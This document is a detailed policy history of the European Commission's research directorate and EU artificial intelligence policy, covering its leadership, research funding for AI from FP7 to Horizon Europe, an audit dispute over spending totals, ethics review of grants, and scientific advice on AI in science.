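# The European Commission's research department (DG RTD) and artificial intelligence policy: a history

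## What DG RTD is, who has led it, and how it shares AI with DG CNECT

The Directorate-General for Research and Innovation (DG RTD) is the European Commission department responsible for the EU's research policy. Its initials come from an older phrase, "research and technological development". Its influence comes mainly from money, since it designs and oversees the Framework Programmes, the EU's multi-year research budgets. The current one, Horizon Europe, covers 2021 to 2027. The programmes pay for research that advances AI itself, and since 2023 DG RTD has also worked on a policy for AI in science, meaning the use of AI as a research tool in any discipline. Another department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), is responsible for the AI Act, the EU's best-known measure on AI, and for a large part of the research money for AI.

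### Commissioners and Directors-General

The Commission proposes EU laws and budgets, and carries them out once the European Parliament and the national governments have agreed to them. Its officials work in departments, most of which are called Directorates-General. A career civil servant, the Director-General, runs each department and reports to a Commissioner. The Commissioner is a politician with a five-year mandate who sets the department's direction, defends it before Parliament and votes on the Commission's collective decisions. When Marc Lemaître got the research post in early 2023, *Commission names its regional-development chief to run Horizon Europe* (Science|Business, 2023) described it as the top civil service job under Mariya Gabriel, then the research Commissioner.

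The President of the Commission decides which departments serve which Commissioner. Ursula von der Leyen last assigned them on 1 December 2024. The European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024) lists DG RTD and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, under Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation. It lists DG CNECT under Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President. The President also sends each Commissioner a mission letter with tasks for the mandate. In her letter to Zaharieva, which Gomez quotes in *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*, von der Leyen asked for a strategy to get more European scientists using AI, and for help in setting up a "European AI Research Council".

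| Commissioner responsible for research | Term |
|---|---|
| Carlos Moedas | November 2014 to November 2019 |
| Mariya Gabriel | December 2019 to May 2023 |
| Vacant; Margrethe Vestager took on research and innovation | from May 2023 |
| Iliana Ivanova | September 2023 to November 2024 |
| Ekaterina Zaharieva | from 1 December 2024 |

| Director-General of DG RTD | Term |
|---|---|
| Robert-Jan Smits | 2010 to early 2018 |
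| Jean-Eric Paquet | April 2018 to summer 2022 |
| Signe Ratso (acting) | until February 2023 |
| Marc Lemaître | from 16 February 2023 |

Zaharieva remains in office. In November 2026, Eunews showed her signing the agreement that brings Australia into Horizon Europe. Lemaître was still Director-General in spring 2026, when the European Commission listed him at the head of the department's management.

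Gabriel had been Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society from July 2017 before she took the research post. She was responsible for DG CNECT when the Commission published its first AI strategy in 2018. Research Professional News reported that DG RTD had had no permanent Director-General since Paquet left in summer 2022 (*Lemaître's appointment to crucial research post comes just in time*) and that Ratso was standing in (*Marc Lemaître to move over from leading urban and regional policy department*). ChatGPT was released that November, while the post was still vacant. Three months after Lemaître arrived as Director-General, Gabriel resigned to return to Bulgarian politics. Vestager, the Executive Vice-President who coordinated digital policy, took over research as well, and held both roles in the summer of 2023. Lemaître presented his plan for a unit on AI in science that July.

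### What the department can and cannot do

On its page *Research and Innovation*, the European Commission says DG RTD develops and carries out research policy and oversees Horizon Europe. The department also leads on a strategy for start-ups and works on the European Research Area, the long effort to join national research systems into one. The Commission lists AI's role in European research as something for the department to "study". DG RTD houses the unit for science advice and ethics, which is the contact point for the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024).

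Most public research in Europe depends on national governments, which remain responsible for universities, academic posts and most public research budgets. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to define and run research programmes, as long as this does not stop member states from running their own. DG RTD can attach conditions to its grants, publish guidance and bring ministries together, but outside the projects it funds it has no general authority over which AI tools a university uses. When the Commission began to prepare guidelines on generative AI in 2023, Liviu Știrbăț, then in Vestager's private office, said that "the member states need to wake up as well", as Science|Business reported in *Commission gears up to confront the risks generative artificial intelligence poses to science* (2023). Mattias Björnmalm of the university association Cesaer wanted the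 Commission to start quickly so that it would not have to adapt to rules that governments had already written.

EU money does not remove this dependence. EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), the record of a Brussels event held by seven university associations, includes a warning that European cooperation cannot make up for insufficient national funding. The associations are lobbying for both EU and national funding, but few people in research policy would dispute the point.

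### From regulation to grant

Each Framework Programme is established by a regulation, which the Commission proposes and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt. Horizon Europe rests on Regulation (EU) 2021/695, which the European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026) cites as its legal basis. DG RTD leads the drafting and consults others. For the programme due to start in 2028, Lemaître described the order of consultation in an interview for Science|Business' *Researching the future*: first the executive agencies, then the other Commission departments, with the results going to a group of outside experts. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for that programme, and Parliament wants at least €200 billion.

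The regulation sets the objectives, the rules and the broad division of the budget. Research topics are set later, in work programmes that usually cover two years and assign a sum of money to each topic. Commission officials have the most influence over what Europe's researchers will work on when these programmes are written. Departments draft the topics in their own fields, DG RTD writes its own share and coordinates the whole, and committees of national officials give their opinion before the Commission adopts the text. The European Commission's *Organisational adjustment involving concerned Units from Directorates B, C, D and E* (2023), a set of internal DG RTD slides that leaked to the press, shows some of the office work involved. Lemaître's managers made one unit responsible for the programming, the programme committees and the budget planning for health and society, and another, on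 green transitions, responsible for contact with the agencies.

Each topic then opens as a call for proposals, and most of the remaining work passes to an executive agency, an office the Commission sets up to run its programmes. The agency receives the applications, engages independent experts to score them, signs grant agreements, pays the winners and follows the projects. The European Research Executive Agency (REA) does this for much of Horizon Europe. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds projects that scientists propose themselves and chooses them on excellence alone, has its own agency, and a third agency covers health and digital technology. On 29 September 2026, for example, the Commission announced an extra €500 million for Horizon Europe and two new calls, whose subjects include AI-driven platforms for the energy system, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe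 gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda to SMEs, AI* (2026). Ten days later, REA's *Horizon Europe's Horizontal Actions 2027* (2026) advertised the calls as ones the agency would manage.

DG RTD used to do far more of this itself. In the middle of the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7, 2007-2013), it managed 45% of the budget, compared with 15% for the ERC's agency and 13% for REA, according to a slide deck from the department (Sieron, 2010). Its activity report for 2018 (European Commission, 2019) still has separate headings for the research budget over which DG RTD had overall responsibility and the part that it implemented. Paquet then pushed the shift much further with a restructuring meant to cut the department's staff by a third and concentrate the rest on policy. Zabala's *A new approach to the management of R&D policy and Horizon Europe*, a consultancy's summary, reports that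 he answered the worry that officials would lose touch with real projects by saying that the agencies are part of the Commission too. The agencies also have more freedom to hire on fixed-term contracts. By August 2023, DG RTD had 950 people and was due to lose another 75 over three years (Science|Business, *Commission's research directorate to develop a new artificial intelligence in science policy*, 2023).

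The length of this chain is a handicap in a field that moves as fast as AI. Science|Business (2025) calculated that most of the calls announced in November 2025 for RAISE, the Commission's virtual institute for AI in science, might not fund projects until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning specialist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained in the same article that Horizon Europe projects then under way had been designed before ChatGPT, and that their teams had little room to change course. Zaharieva has said she wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

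### The border with DG CNECT

Since at least FP7, DG RTD has shared the Framework Programmes' work on computing with another department, which has handled the larger part. In FP7 that department was the Directorate-General for Information Society and Media (DG INFSO), which was responsible for the information-technology theme. According to Sieron's breakdown, DG INFSO managed 13% of the whole programme, as much as REA. In July 2012 the Commission replaced DG INFSO with DG CNECT, which took over the research along with telecoms and media policy.

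The arrangement for Horizon 2020 (2014-2020) is the best documented. DG CNECT set the strategy for research on information and communication technologies, and the European Commission described that remit as running from basic research to market uptake, across all the programme's main parts. The *Support study for the interim evaluation of Horizon 2020* lists what counted as DG CNECT's:

- schemes for "future and emerging technologies", including high-performance computing, in the part of the programme for excellent science;
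- the information-technology strand of the industrial part, with its public-private partnerships;
- particular topics within the societal challenges, such as digital tools for health and ageing.

To evaluate the industrial strand, the European Commission drew on a self-assessment that DG CNECT's staff had filled in. Research on AI itself fell mostly under these headings. DG RTD kept fields such as health, where its September 2015 organisation chart lists units for personalised medicine and infectious diseases (European Commission, 2015). Projects there could use machine learning, but as a tool for medical research. The ERC was the main exception to this division, because a computer scientist with a good idea could win one of its grants without any official having chosen AI as a topic.

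Horizon Europe makes the division of work between DG RTD and DG CNECT harder to see, because it puts digital technology, industry and space together in Cluster 4. In a planning document for 2020, the European Commission listed Horizon Europe, with its large digital part, among four funding programmes relevant to DG CNECT, but this does not show which department writes which topic. Von der Leyen's allocation of responsibilities in December 2024 is a better guide. The Health and Digital Executive Agency, which runs the Cluster 4 calls, works for five Commissioners, including Virkkunen and Zaharieva. In practice, DG CNECT has kept the lead on AI, data and robotics, while DG RTD deals with industrial research. DG RTD's side also involves other departments, as Zaharieva draws on the education department for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund doctoral and postdoctoral training.

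Responsibility for regulation is much clearer. In May 2024 the Commission reorganised a directorate of DG CNECT into the AI Office, which applies the AI Act to general-purpose models and is headed by Lucilla Sioli, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported. Virkkunen answers questions about the office's capacity. Agence Europe put its staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The Commission also had scientific expertise outside DG RTD. According to the Joint Research Centre's own *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), JRC scientists helped to define terms such as "general-purpose AI" and advised at critical points in the negotiations on the Act.

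That left DG RTD with AI in science, and DG CNECT with most of what people in Brussels call science for AI, meaning research that advances the technology. This division is a working rule, not a strict one. The European Commission's *Commission hosts high-level roundtable on advancing science with AI* (2024) describes a meeting of experts on both subjects that Virkkunen and Zaharieva hosted together eleven days after taking office.

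### A unit for AI in science

Until 2023 DG RTD had no unit with AI in science in its name. Lemaître's managers presented a plan for one to staff on 5 July 2023, in the slides that later leaked. The unit would be called "Industry 5.0 and AI in science" and sit in the directorate for industrial research. Half of its brief concerned Industry 5.0, the Commission's label for manufacturing that puts workers and sustainability first. The other half was to develop a policy on AI in science through a survey of trends, a policy brief, guidelines on generative AI and a policy concept based on advice from the Commission's scientific advisers. The unit would also be DG RTD's "focal point" for the research side of digital policies, which suggests that another department was responsible for the policies themselves.

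Lemaître hoped to finish the reorganisation by 1 November. In early October officials were still setting the unit up, so it can hardly have begun work in its final form before the last months of 2023. Știrbăț told Science|Business that the Commission would now ask what help science itself needed, after long focusing on how science could help other policies. He also wanted to start with how AI tools affect the way people write and judge applications to Horizon Europe. The policy brief was published, and Utrecht University's *AI in Science* summarises its main aim as faster uptake of AI by scientists, with fewer barriers and better access to data and computing power.

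Știrbăț later moved from Vestager's office to run the unit, and by November 2025 his title was head of unit for AI in science. At the launch of RAISE in Copenhagen, he discussed the next Framework Programme, in which the Commission wants to include a large project on "next-generation AI". Știrbăț described the project as a search for what comes after large language models, perhaps systems based on physics. This would be research on AI itself, which DG CNECT and DG INFSO had been responsible for since FP7.

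## How EU research programmes paid for AI, from FP7 to Horizon Europe

### FP7: robots and the first ERC grants

According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's first AI strategy, the Framework Programmes have included AI since 2004, three years before FP7 began, and the early funding focused on robotics. In FP7, DG INFSO ran this research as part of its information-technology theme, under the heading of cognitive systems and robotics. A cognitive system then meant a machine that could perceive its surroundings, learn from them and act with some independence. Most people would now call this AI, but because it went by other names at the time, total FP7 spending on AI is hard to reconstruct.

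The ERC, which started work in 2007, published its first full analysis of the AI work in its portfolio in March 2024. It had funded 1,048 projects with more than €2 billion since 2007, or roughly €2 million each, according to Agence Europe's *ERC publishes analysis of its project portfolio from perspective of artificial intelligence*. The count includes projects that use AI as a tool as well as those that develop it. The figures cover FP7, Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, so they overlap with the totals for those programmes.

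Much of the ERC's money for AI is recent. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) puts ERC grants for AI in science at about €450 million in 2023. If the two figures use the same definition, that year accounts for more than a fifth of the total. Because the ERC sets no topics, the growth came from scientists' own proposals.

### Horizon 2020 before there was a strategy

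Horizon 2020 began in 2014 with no dedicated AI budget. Its clearest commitment to AI was a public-private partnership on robotics. In such partnerships, an industry association helps the Commission choose topics for calls, and companies promise to invest alongside the EU. The EU committed up to €700 million for 2014-2020, and the private side €2.1 billion. Another partnership covered big data. The results of EU funding that the Commission later advertised included a driverless farm vehicle that removes weeds mechanically, so that farmers need less pesticide, and a robotic device to restore mobility to amputees.

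The European Commission counted around €1.1 billion in "AI-related" funding for 2014-2017. This total included big data, health, rehabilitation, transport and space, so it covered projects in the fields of both DG CNECT and DG RTD.

The Commission estimated the whole EU's spending on AI research by extrapolating from its own budget. Since 2014, AI had made up about 13% of the Commission's research spending on information and communication technologies, and the Commission assumed that the share was similar for governments and companies. This gave €4-5 billion for public and private research in 2017. The method is crude, but the Commission used the result as the starting point for its targets.

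### The 2018 strategy and the Coordinated Plan

In October 2017 the EU's heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. *EU policy on artificial intelligence*, Rocha's policy history for the academies that support the Commission's scientific advisers, begins a few months earlier, with the Commission's review of its Digital Single Market strategy. The origin of AI policy in digital policy helps to explain who took charge of it.

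The Commission adopted the AI strategy on 25 April 2018. It had three aims:

- to strengthen the EU's technological and industrial capacity and spread AI through the economy;
- to prepare for changes in jobs, education and training;
- to ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework.

Research money came under the first of these.

DG CNECT led the work. The European Commission's *Current and upcoming EU actions and funding related to AI*, an overview from November 2018, carries the name of DG CNECT's robotics and AI unit. That month Khalil Rouhana, one of DG CNECT's deputy directors-general, previewed the follow-up plan at a round table, according to Agence Europe's *Commission unveils some action points from its coordinated plan on artificial intelligence*. DG RTD's contribution is harder to isolate. It coordinated Horizon 2020, which supplied the new research money. In early 2018 it also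 published a report by an expert group on industrial technologies that recognised AI as a "key enabling technology", a label that helps a subject get into research budgets. The planned ethics guidelines were to build on work by the European Group on Ethics, an independent panel that DG RTD supports.

The European Commission pledged to spend around €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020 on AI in 2018-2020. This figure covered the whole programme, so it does not show how much would go to DG RTD's own topics. The Commission called it an increase of around 70%, although its own figures imply a rise of more than 80%, from an average of €275 million a year to €500 million. It expected the partnerships with industry to bring in another €2.5 billion. Its goal for all public and private investment in AI in the EU was €20 billion over the three years, and then more than €20 billion a year for a decade, nearly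 all of which would have to come from governments and companies.

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed on 7 December, after talks with the member states. The Commission's press release that day, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), lists investment, data, talent and trust as the areas for joint action. The plan was not binding. Of its 60 measures, 43 were for the Commission and 17 were recommendations to governments, according to *Ambición de UE en materia de inteligencia artificial* (2024; English title *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The Court found that only ten countries had published a national AI strategy by the plan's deadline of June 2019. It also found that the measures on research investment set no research priorities,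 whereas the American plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 detailed which techniques to pursue.

The Commission revised the plan in April 2021. It named seven priority sectors, including health, robotics and agriculture, and aimed to invest €1 billion a year in AI from 2021 to 2027. The target covered Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a new programme that pays mostly for putting technology to use, for example through test facilities and supercomputers. The €20 billion goal did not change. EU investment had grown faster than the 2018 plan required, but the gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors.

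### What the auditors found

The Court published its findings on 29 May 2024 as Special Report 08/2024. The auditors covered research spending from 2014 to 2022 and the coordination of the plans from 2018 to 2023. They interviewed officials at DG CNECT, DG RTD, the JRC, the European Innovation Council (EIC) and the European Investment Fund. They also surveyed 27 national authorities, of which 20 replied. To see what became of the research, they examined ten finished Horizon 2020 projects on the environment, smart mobility and industrial robotics, and visited the teams.

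AI projects were not systematically tagged before Horizon Europe, so the European Court of Auditors had to search for them to work out how much the Commission had spent. It extracted the grants from the Commission's management systems and kept those with terms such as "machine learning" or "deep learning" in the title. By that count, the Commission signed €1.4 billion in grants in 2018-2020, just short of its €1.5 billion target, and another €1.4 billion in 2021-2022, when the target was €2 billion.

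The auditors attributed this €600 million shortfall mainly to Horizon Europe's late start. Parliament and the Council adopted the programme only in April 2021, the first work programme came out in June, and the Commission awarded very few AI grants that year. Of the seven priority sectors, only health, robotics and smart mobility each received at least a tenth of Horizon Europe's AI grants.

The Commission coordinated AI research less well than it funded it. Money for AI passed through DG CNECT, DG RTD, the JRC, several executive agencies and the European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), and no single body oversaw the projects. The EU paid for three classifications of types of AI without coordinating them, one from a Horizon 2020 project called VISION, one from the EIT and one from the JRC. The member states' expert group on AI hardly discussed the plans' research agenda between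 2018 and 2022. A different Commission group worked on digital research for Horizon Europe in the same period, and the auditors found no coordination between the two groups. Research was the largest item of public support in the policy, which makes this a more serious failing than a slow year for grants.

The ten projects are too few to generalise from, but in each one Commission staff checked during the project that the team was planning to use its results, and did not check afterwards whether it had. The exploitation plan for one project, on cybersecurity for self-driving vehicles, grew from about 8 pages in the proposal to 47 at the halfway stage and 117 at the end, but the project led to no commercial product. In another case, an American company bought a German software firm that had received EIC money, and the firm asked to transfer its intellectual property to the new parent. The executive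 agency assessed the request and did not object, but the auditors judged its assessment incomplete.

Private money was also hard to attract. The EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects in Horizon 2020, only slightly less than the 78% it paid across the whole programme. Its share was 91% in the robotics partnership, where companies might have been expected to pay more. The partnerships reported meeting their targets for companies' wider investment, but they relied on an anonymised survey that the auditors could not verify.

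The auditors also found that finished AI projects had produced 0.65 patent applications per €10 million of EU funding, compared with 0.87 for Horizon 2020 as a whole, and concluded that AI research needed to be more applied. The patent figures are weak evidence for this, because AI researchers tend to publish their methods and release their code, and European patent law excludes computer programs as such. AI grants were also probably newer than average, which left less time to file, since by the auditors' count the Commission signed most of them after 2017. Horizon 2020 as a whole was far below its most ambitious target, three applications per €10 million in its industrial part.

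### The Commission's reply

In its reply, published with the Court's report, the European Commission put the figure for 2021-2022 at more than €3 billion rather than €1.4 billion. It said Horizon Europe and Digital Europe had "mobilised" that sum in calls for proposals, well over €1 billion a year. It conceded that the 2018 investment target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after the arrival of generative AI, and agreed to work out a new one using OECD data.

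The Commission rejected two recommendations from the auditors on measurement. The first was to create a common framework for tagging AI money across all EU spending. The Commission answered that the agreement behind the 2021-2027 budget required it to track spending on only climate, biodiversity and gender equality. It said that without similar provisions for AI in each programme's rules, it could not count on getting the data, and that collecting them would burden governments and grant holders. The second recommendation was to set performance targets and indicators specific to AI. The Commission replied that Horizon Europe and Digital Europe already had their own indicators, that AI was changing too fast for specific indicators to stay relevant, and that adding them would increase reporting for little benefit.

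The Commission's legal argument is persuasive for money that national authorities handle, but much less so for Horizon Europe, where the Commission already tags AI projects and had just used those tags to dispute the auditors' total. The Commission has a better case on indicators, as the patent figures show how misleading a single number can be. EU governments took a position closer to the auditors'. In conclusions of 5 November 2024, the Council of the EU agreed that measurable targets and indicators were necessary, as long as they did not increase the burden on anyone.

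### Why the totals differ

| Period | Target | Auditors' count | Commission's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014-2017 | – | €0.4 billion | €1.1 billion |
| 2018-2020 | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion | – |
| 2021-2022 | €2 billion | €1.4 billion | over €3 billion |

The auditors' total for 2021-2022 was less than half of the Commission's, and the choice of programmes explains none of the gap. Both counted Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and the auditors also included €200 million in late grants from Horizon 2020.

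Which projects count as AI matters more. The auditors' search missed every project without an AI term in its title, and the title of a project that trains a model to read cancer scans may well mention only cancer. The Commission's tags cover the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so they would include that project, but they may also include projects that use AI as a minor tool and spend most of their money on something else.

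The two sides also measured the money at different stages. The auditors added up signed grants, while the Commission added up the money in its calls. A call from 2022 often leads to a signature in 2023, outside the period that the auditors covered.

Neither the Commission nor the auditors have worked out how much of the gap comes from each cause. For 2014-2017, the Commission's total was almost three times as high as the auditors'. Timing can hardly explain this, because the calls of those years had long since turned into grants by the time the auditors searched. Most of the difference must therefore come from the definition of AI, and a similar ratio would more than account for the gap in 2021-2022.

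If so, the verdict on 2018-2020 needs some correction, because the Commission made its pledge using a broad definition of AI and the auditors checked it using a narrow one. Under its own definition, the Commission probably spent well over €1.5 billion. The auditors' figures also rose steeply, from €0.4 billion in four years to €1.4 billion in three, perhaps partly because applicants had more reason to put AI in their titles after 2018.

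The figures for the EIC raise the same difficulty. The EIC gives grants to start-ups and also buys shares in them through a fund. The European Court of Auditors calculated that by the end of 2022 the fund had paid out €43.8 million, 2.5% of its budget, to companies working with AI. The European Commission objected that this left out the grants. It cited more than €440 million for 2021-2023, but that sum combined grants with proposed share purchases. In its 2025 strategy, the Commission put the EIC's investment in AI at more than €400 million for 2021-2024, including more than €150 million in 2024. The later figure is lower even though it covers an extra year, probably because some of the proposed purchases had not gone through.

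### The aim of doubling by 2028

By October 2025 the Commission was reporting AI funding totals for Horizon Europe alone. It counted €6.4 billion for 2021-2024 and another €1.6 billion in the 2025 work programme, or €8 billion over five years. The 2021 plan had foreseen €7 billion over seven years from two programmes.

Spending on AI also seems to have been roughly flat, judging by these figures. The sum for 2025 is no higher than the average of the previous four years, even though ChatGPT was released during that period. However, the 2025 figure may leave out money from the ERC, the EIC and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, because the European Commission describes them as sources of additional funding for AI in science.

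Of the €1.6 billion for 2025, about €0.7 billion is for AI in science, DG RTD's own field. The remaining €0.9 billion presumably pays for research on AI itself and for its use outside science. The Commission wants to double both the total and the part for science by 2028, to about €3.2 billion and €1.4 billion a year. The new total is in line with the "over €3 billion" in an announcement by the European Commission (2025).

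No newer total seems to have appeared in 2026, and any new total would be hard to check. In June the think tank Open Future (2026) reported that the EU still had no consistent method for tagging AI spending across its programmes, although the auditors had asked for one two years earlier.

The Commission has promised only to "seek" the increase. It cannot deliver it alone, because 2028 falls in the next Framework Programme and the Commission does not set that programme's budget. It has proposed €175 billion, nearly double Horizon Europe's budget of about €95 billion. If that amount is approved, doubling the money for AI would raise AI's share of the research budget only slightly.

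## Ethics rules, scientific advice and guidance for researchers

### The ethics group's statement of 2018

DG RTD cannot regulate AI, but it supports two groups of independent advisers and administers the ethics rules for EU research grants. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) was the first of the two groups to deal with AI. Its 15 members adopted their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* on 9 March 2018, about seven weeks before the Commission published its AI strategy. The group's office was in DG RTD's scientific advice unit. Commission staff helped to prepare the statement, but the views in it were the group's own.

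The EGE put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it objected to the word. In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to choose one's own rules and goals. The group argued that only human beings have this capacity, so nobody could pass moral responsibility to a machine, and people had to be able to intervene in decisions about other people. The EGE borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. It also complained that discussions of self-driving cars focused on whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash and neglected the design decisions that led to the danger.

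The statement proposed nine principles:

- human dignity;
- autonomy;
- responsibility;
- justice, equity and solidarity;
- democracy;
- the rule of law and accountability;
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity;
- data protection and privacy;
- sustainability.

Some of the EGE's proposals under these headings were specific. It wanted legal limits on leading people to believe they were dealing with a human being, and it raised the possibility of a right to meaningful human contact. Others, such as the call for AI to contribute to global justice, gave developers little practical guidance. The group also feared "ethics shopping", in which companies move their AI work to places with lower standards. It asked the Commission to start developing an international ethical and legal framework and to find out whether existing law was sufficient.

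The Commission was then setting up its High-Level Expert Group on AI, and it announced that month that the group would draft ethics guidelines "building on" the EGE's statement. Delft Design for Values' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) went further and called the statement the cornerstone of the coming guidelines, though the institute's scientific director, Jeroen van den Hoven, had been the EGE's rapporteur.

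The expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. They contain four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven practical requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. They cover most of the EGE's concerns, although democracy and the rule of law no longer have their own headings. This similarity is weak evidence that the EGE influenced the guidelines, because several other bodies had published similar principles by early 2018, and the EGE itself listed many of them.

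### How a grant passes ethics review

DG RTD has more direct influence over the projects that the EU pays for. Everyone who applies to Horizon Europe fills in a table of ethics issues, to which the European Commission (2021) added AI as a new item when the programme began. Fernandez-Ranada (2026), in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a briefing for applicants, describes what happens next:

1. An applicant who answers yes to any question in the table writes a self-assessment, which explains the issue and how the team will deal with it.
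2. After the scientific ranking, ethics experts screen the proposals on the main and reserve lists. They clear those that raise no issues. Where the issues are ordinary, they leave the team to handle them under national and EU law, but they can order a later check or the appointment of an independent ethics adviser.
3. Serious or complex cases go to at least four outside experts for a full assessment. These experts can clear the proposal, ask for more information or attach requirements to the grant.
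4. During the project, the experts' decisions may lead to ethics checks or reviews.

Serious cases include systematically monitoring individuals and transferring sensitive data to countries with inadequate protection without people's knowledge or explicit consent. The assessors can find a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which is reserved for exceptional cases, so they can change a project much more easily than they can stop it.

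Once a grant is awarded, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, according to the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), so the team's promises can become binding obligations that the Commission may later audit.

For AI, the guide refers applicants to a method called ethics by design, which came partly from EU-funded research projects. *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation from one of these projects, SHERPA, warned that researchers in the Framework Programmes lacked ethical awareness and guidance on AI, and urged DG RTD and the Research Executive Agency to provide training and guidelines. DG RTD then asked a panel of experts for a guidance document. Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote the resulting document, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, and staff from DG RTD's research ethics team were among the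 reviewers.

The guidance sets out six principles, close to those of the 2019 guidelines, and turns them into tasks for six phases of development: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, preparing data, detailed development, and testing. Another part covers the use of AI systems that a team buys or deploys. The method is voluntary, although "MUST" appears in capitals throughout, and an applicant who promises in a self-assessment to follow it may be bound by that promise. The published text still contains what look like two reviewers' comments, including one about whether to add requirements on data trusts.

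### An example: patient records

Suppose three hospitals and a university want to train a model to detect early heart failure from existing patient records. Their proposal would raise at least four of the issues in the Commission's guide.

| Issue | What the proposal must explain | What the team must keep on file or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | Why the project needs the data, and why anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, if that is the case | A declaration that it complies with the law of the country where the data were collected |
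| Reuse of existing records | Where the records come from, what the team will do with them and how it will protect patients' rights | Confirmation of a lawful basis, and the data owner's permission where applicable |
| Possible discrimination | How the team will avoid bias | – |
| Influence on medical decisions | How doctors will keep meaningful control, and how patients will learn of the AI's role | Information sheets and consent forms, if relevant |

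Pseudonymised records have no names, but a separate key can link them back to patients, so data protection law still applies. Fully anonymised records fall outside that law but can still raise ethical problems, for example if a model trained on them works badly for one group of patients.

If the records stayed in the hospitals and the team had described its safeguards well, the screeners might leave the rest to the hospitals' own ethics committees. A partner outside the EU would complicate the review, because even remote access to a server counts as a data transfer, as Fernandez-Ranada points out. The proposal might then go to a full assessment, and the experts could require an independent ethics adviser. Either way, under the rules Karatzas (2022) presented, the team would need every approval required for a task, including any from an ethics committee or data protection authority, before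 starting that task.

Ethics by design would add work on the model itself. Dainow and Brey tell developers to assume that data are biased until they have shown otherwise. If doctors at the three hospitals had often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn to miss it too. The team would test the model on different groups of patients. It could also use counterfactual evaluation, changing only a patient's recorded sex or ethnicity to see whether the prediction changed. Some differences between the sexes may be medically justified, so a doctor would need to judge whether a changed prediction showed bias. Before finishing, the team would check that doctors understood the model's output, and would treat an ethical failure as seriously as a software bug.

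This review covers only applications for EU funding, and its instructions are becoming outdated. In March 2026 Fernandez-Ranada was still directing applicants to the July 2021 guide, which predates ChatGPT and lists the AI Act as a proposal.

### Scientific advice on AI in science

The ethics review was designed mainly around the AI that a project builds or uses. After ChatGPT's release, the Commission also had to consider how AI would affect research in general. DG RTD's policy brief of December 2023 set out the opportunities and challenges. By then the Commission had asked for outside advice.

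Vestager requested the advice in July 2023, while she was acting research Commissioner, according to the report of a foresight workshop held for the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The final advice also lists her successor, Ivanova, as a requester. The advice came through the Scientific Advice Mechanism (SAM), in which SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, reviews the evidence and the seven chief advisors then make recommendations. Vestager and Ivanova received the evidence review and the recommendations on 15 April 2024, as European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science* (2024) reported.

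SAPEA's evidence review for the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors identified unequal resources as the main obstacle. Academic institutions released most of the significant machine-learning systems until 2014, when industry took the lead, and few universities could now afford the computing power to compete. Scientists who relied on commercial models often could not see how those models worked, which made their results harder to check and reproduce. SAPEA's policy options included a publicly funded research facility, better training, and a public ranking of journals by scientific rigour and integrity.

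The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors found that the EU had no dedicated policy to help scientists take up AI. Its main proposal was a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give researchers in publicly funded, non-profit institutions:

- large amounts of computing power and a cloud service;
- a store of carefully collected datasets;
- access to specialists from other disciplines;
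- research standards and training.

The advisors wanted a network that could add new centres as needs changed. People had been calling for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but CERN needs a single site for its accelerators. The advisors gave priority to helping scientists in any field, especially fields where AI was still rare, over pursuing a single flagship goal. A separate European AI in science council would provide flexible funding. RAISE later adopted much of the idea of a distributed institute.

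The advisors found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, knew little or nothing about how to use existing tools and infrastructure. This complicates the case for a new institute, which could make the system more confusing. To address this, the advisors asked for EDIRAS to coordinate with existing bodies and for a campaign to tell researchers what was available. They also acknowledged in March 2024 that conclusive evidence of AI's effect on the quality and productivity of EU research was lacking. This was one reason they wanted a permanent centre to monitor AI in science, which the new AI Office would not do in enough detail.

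### The research exemption in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors explained the exemption as a way to make AI safe on the European market without hindering research.

The heart-failure model would be exempt as long as it was used only for research. It would lose the exemption if a hospital began using it to diagnose patients or a company put it on the market. Data protection law would apply throughout.

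ChatGPT does not qualify for the exemption, because OpenAI did not develop it solely for research. But most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that provide them, so few apply to a biologist who uses one to summarise papers. Data protection and copyright law limit what the biologist may upload or copy, but they do not settle whether she should disclose her use of AI or may use it to review a colleague's work. Scientists depend mostly on guidance from universities, journals and funders for such questions.

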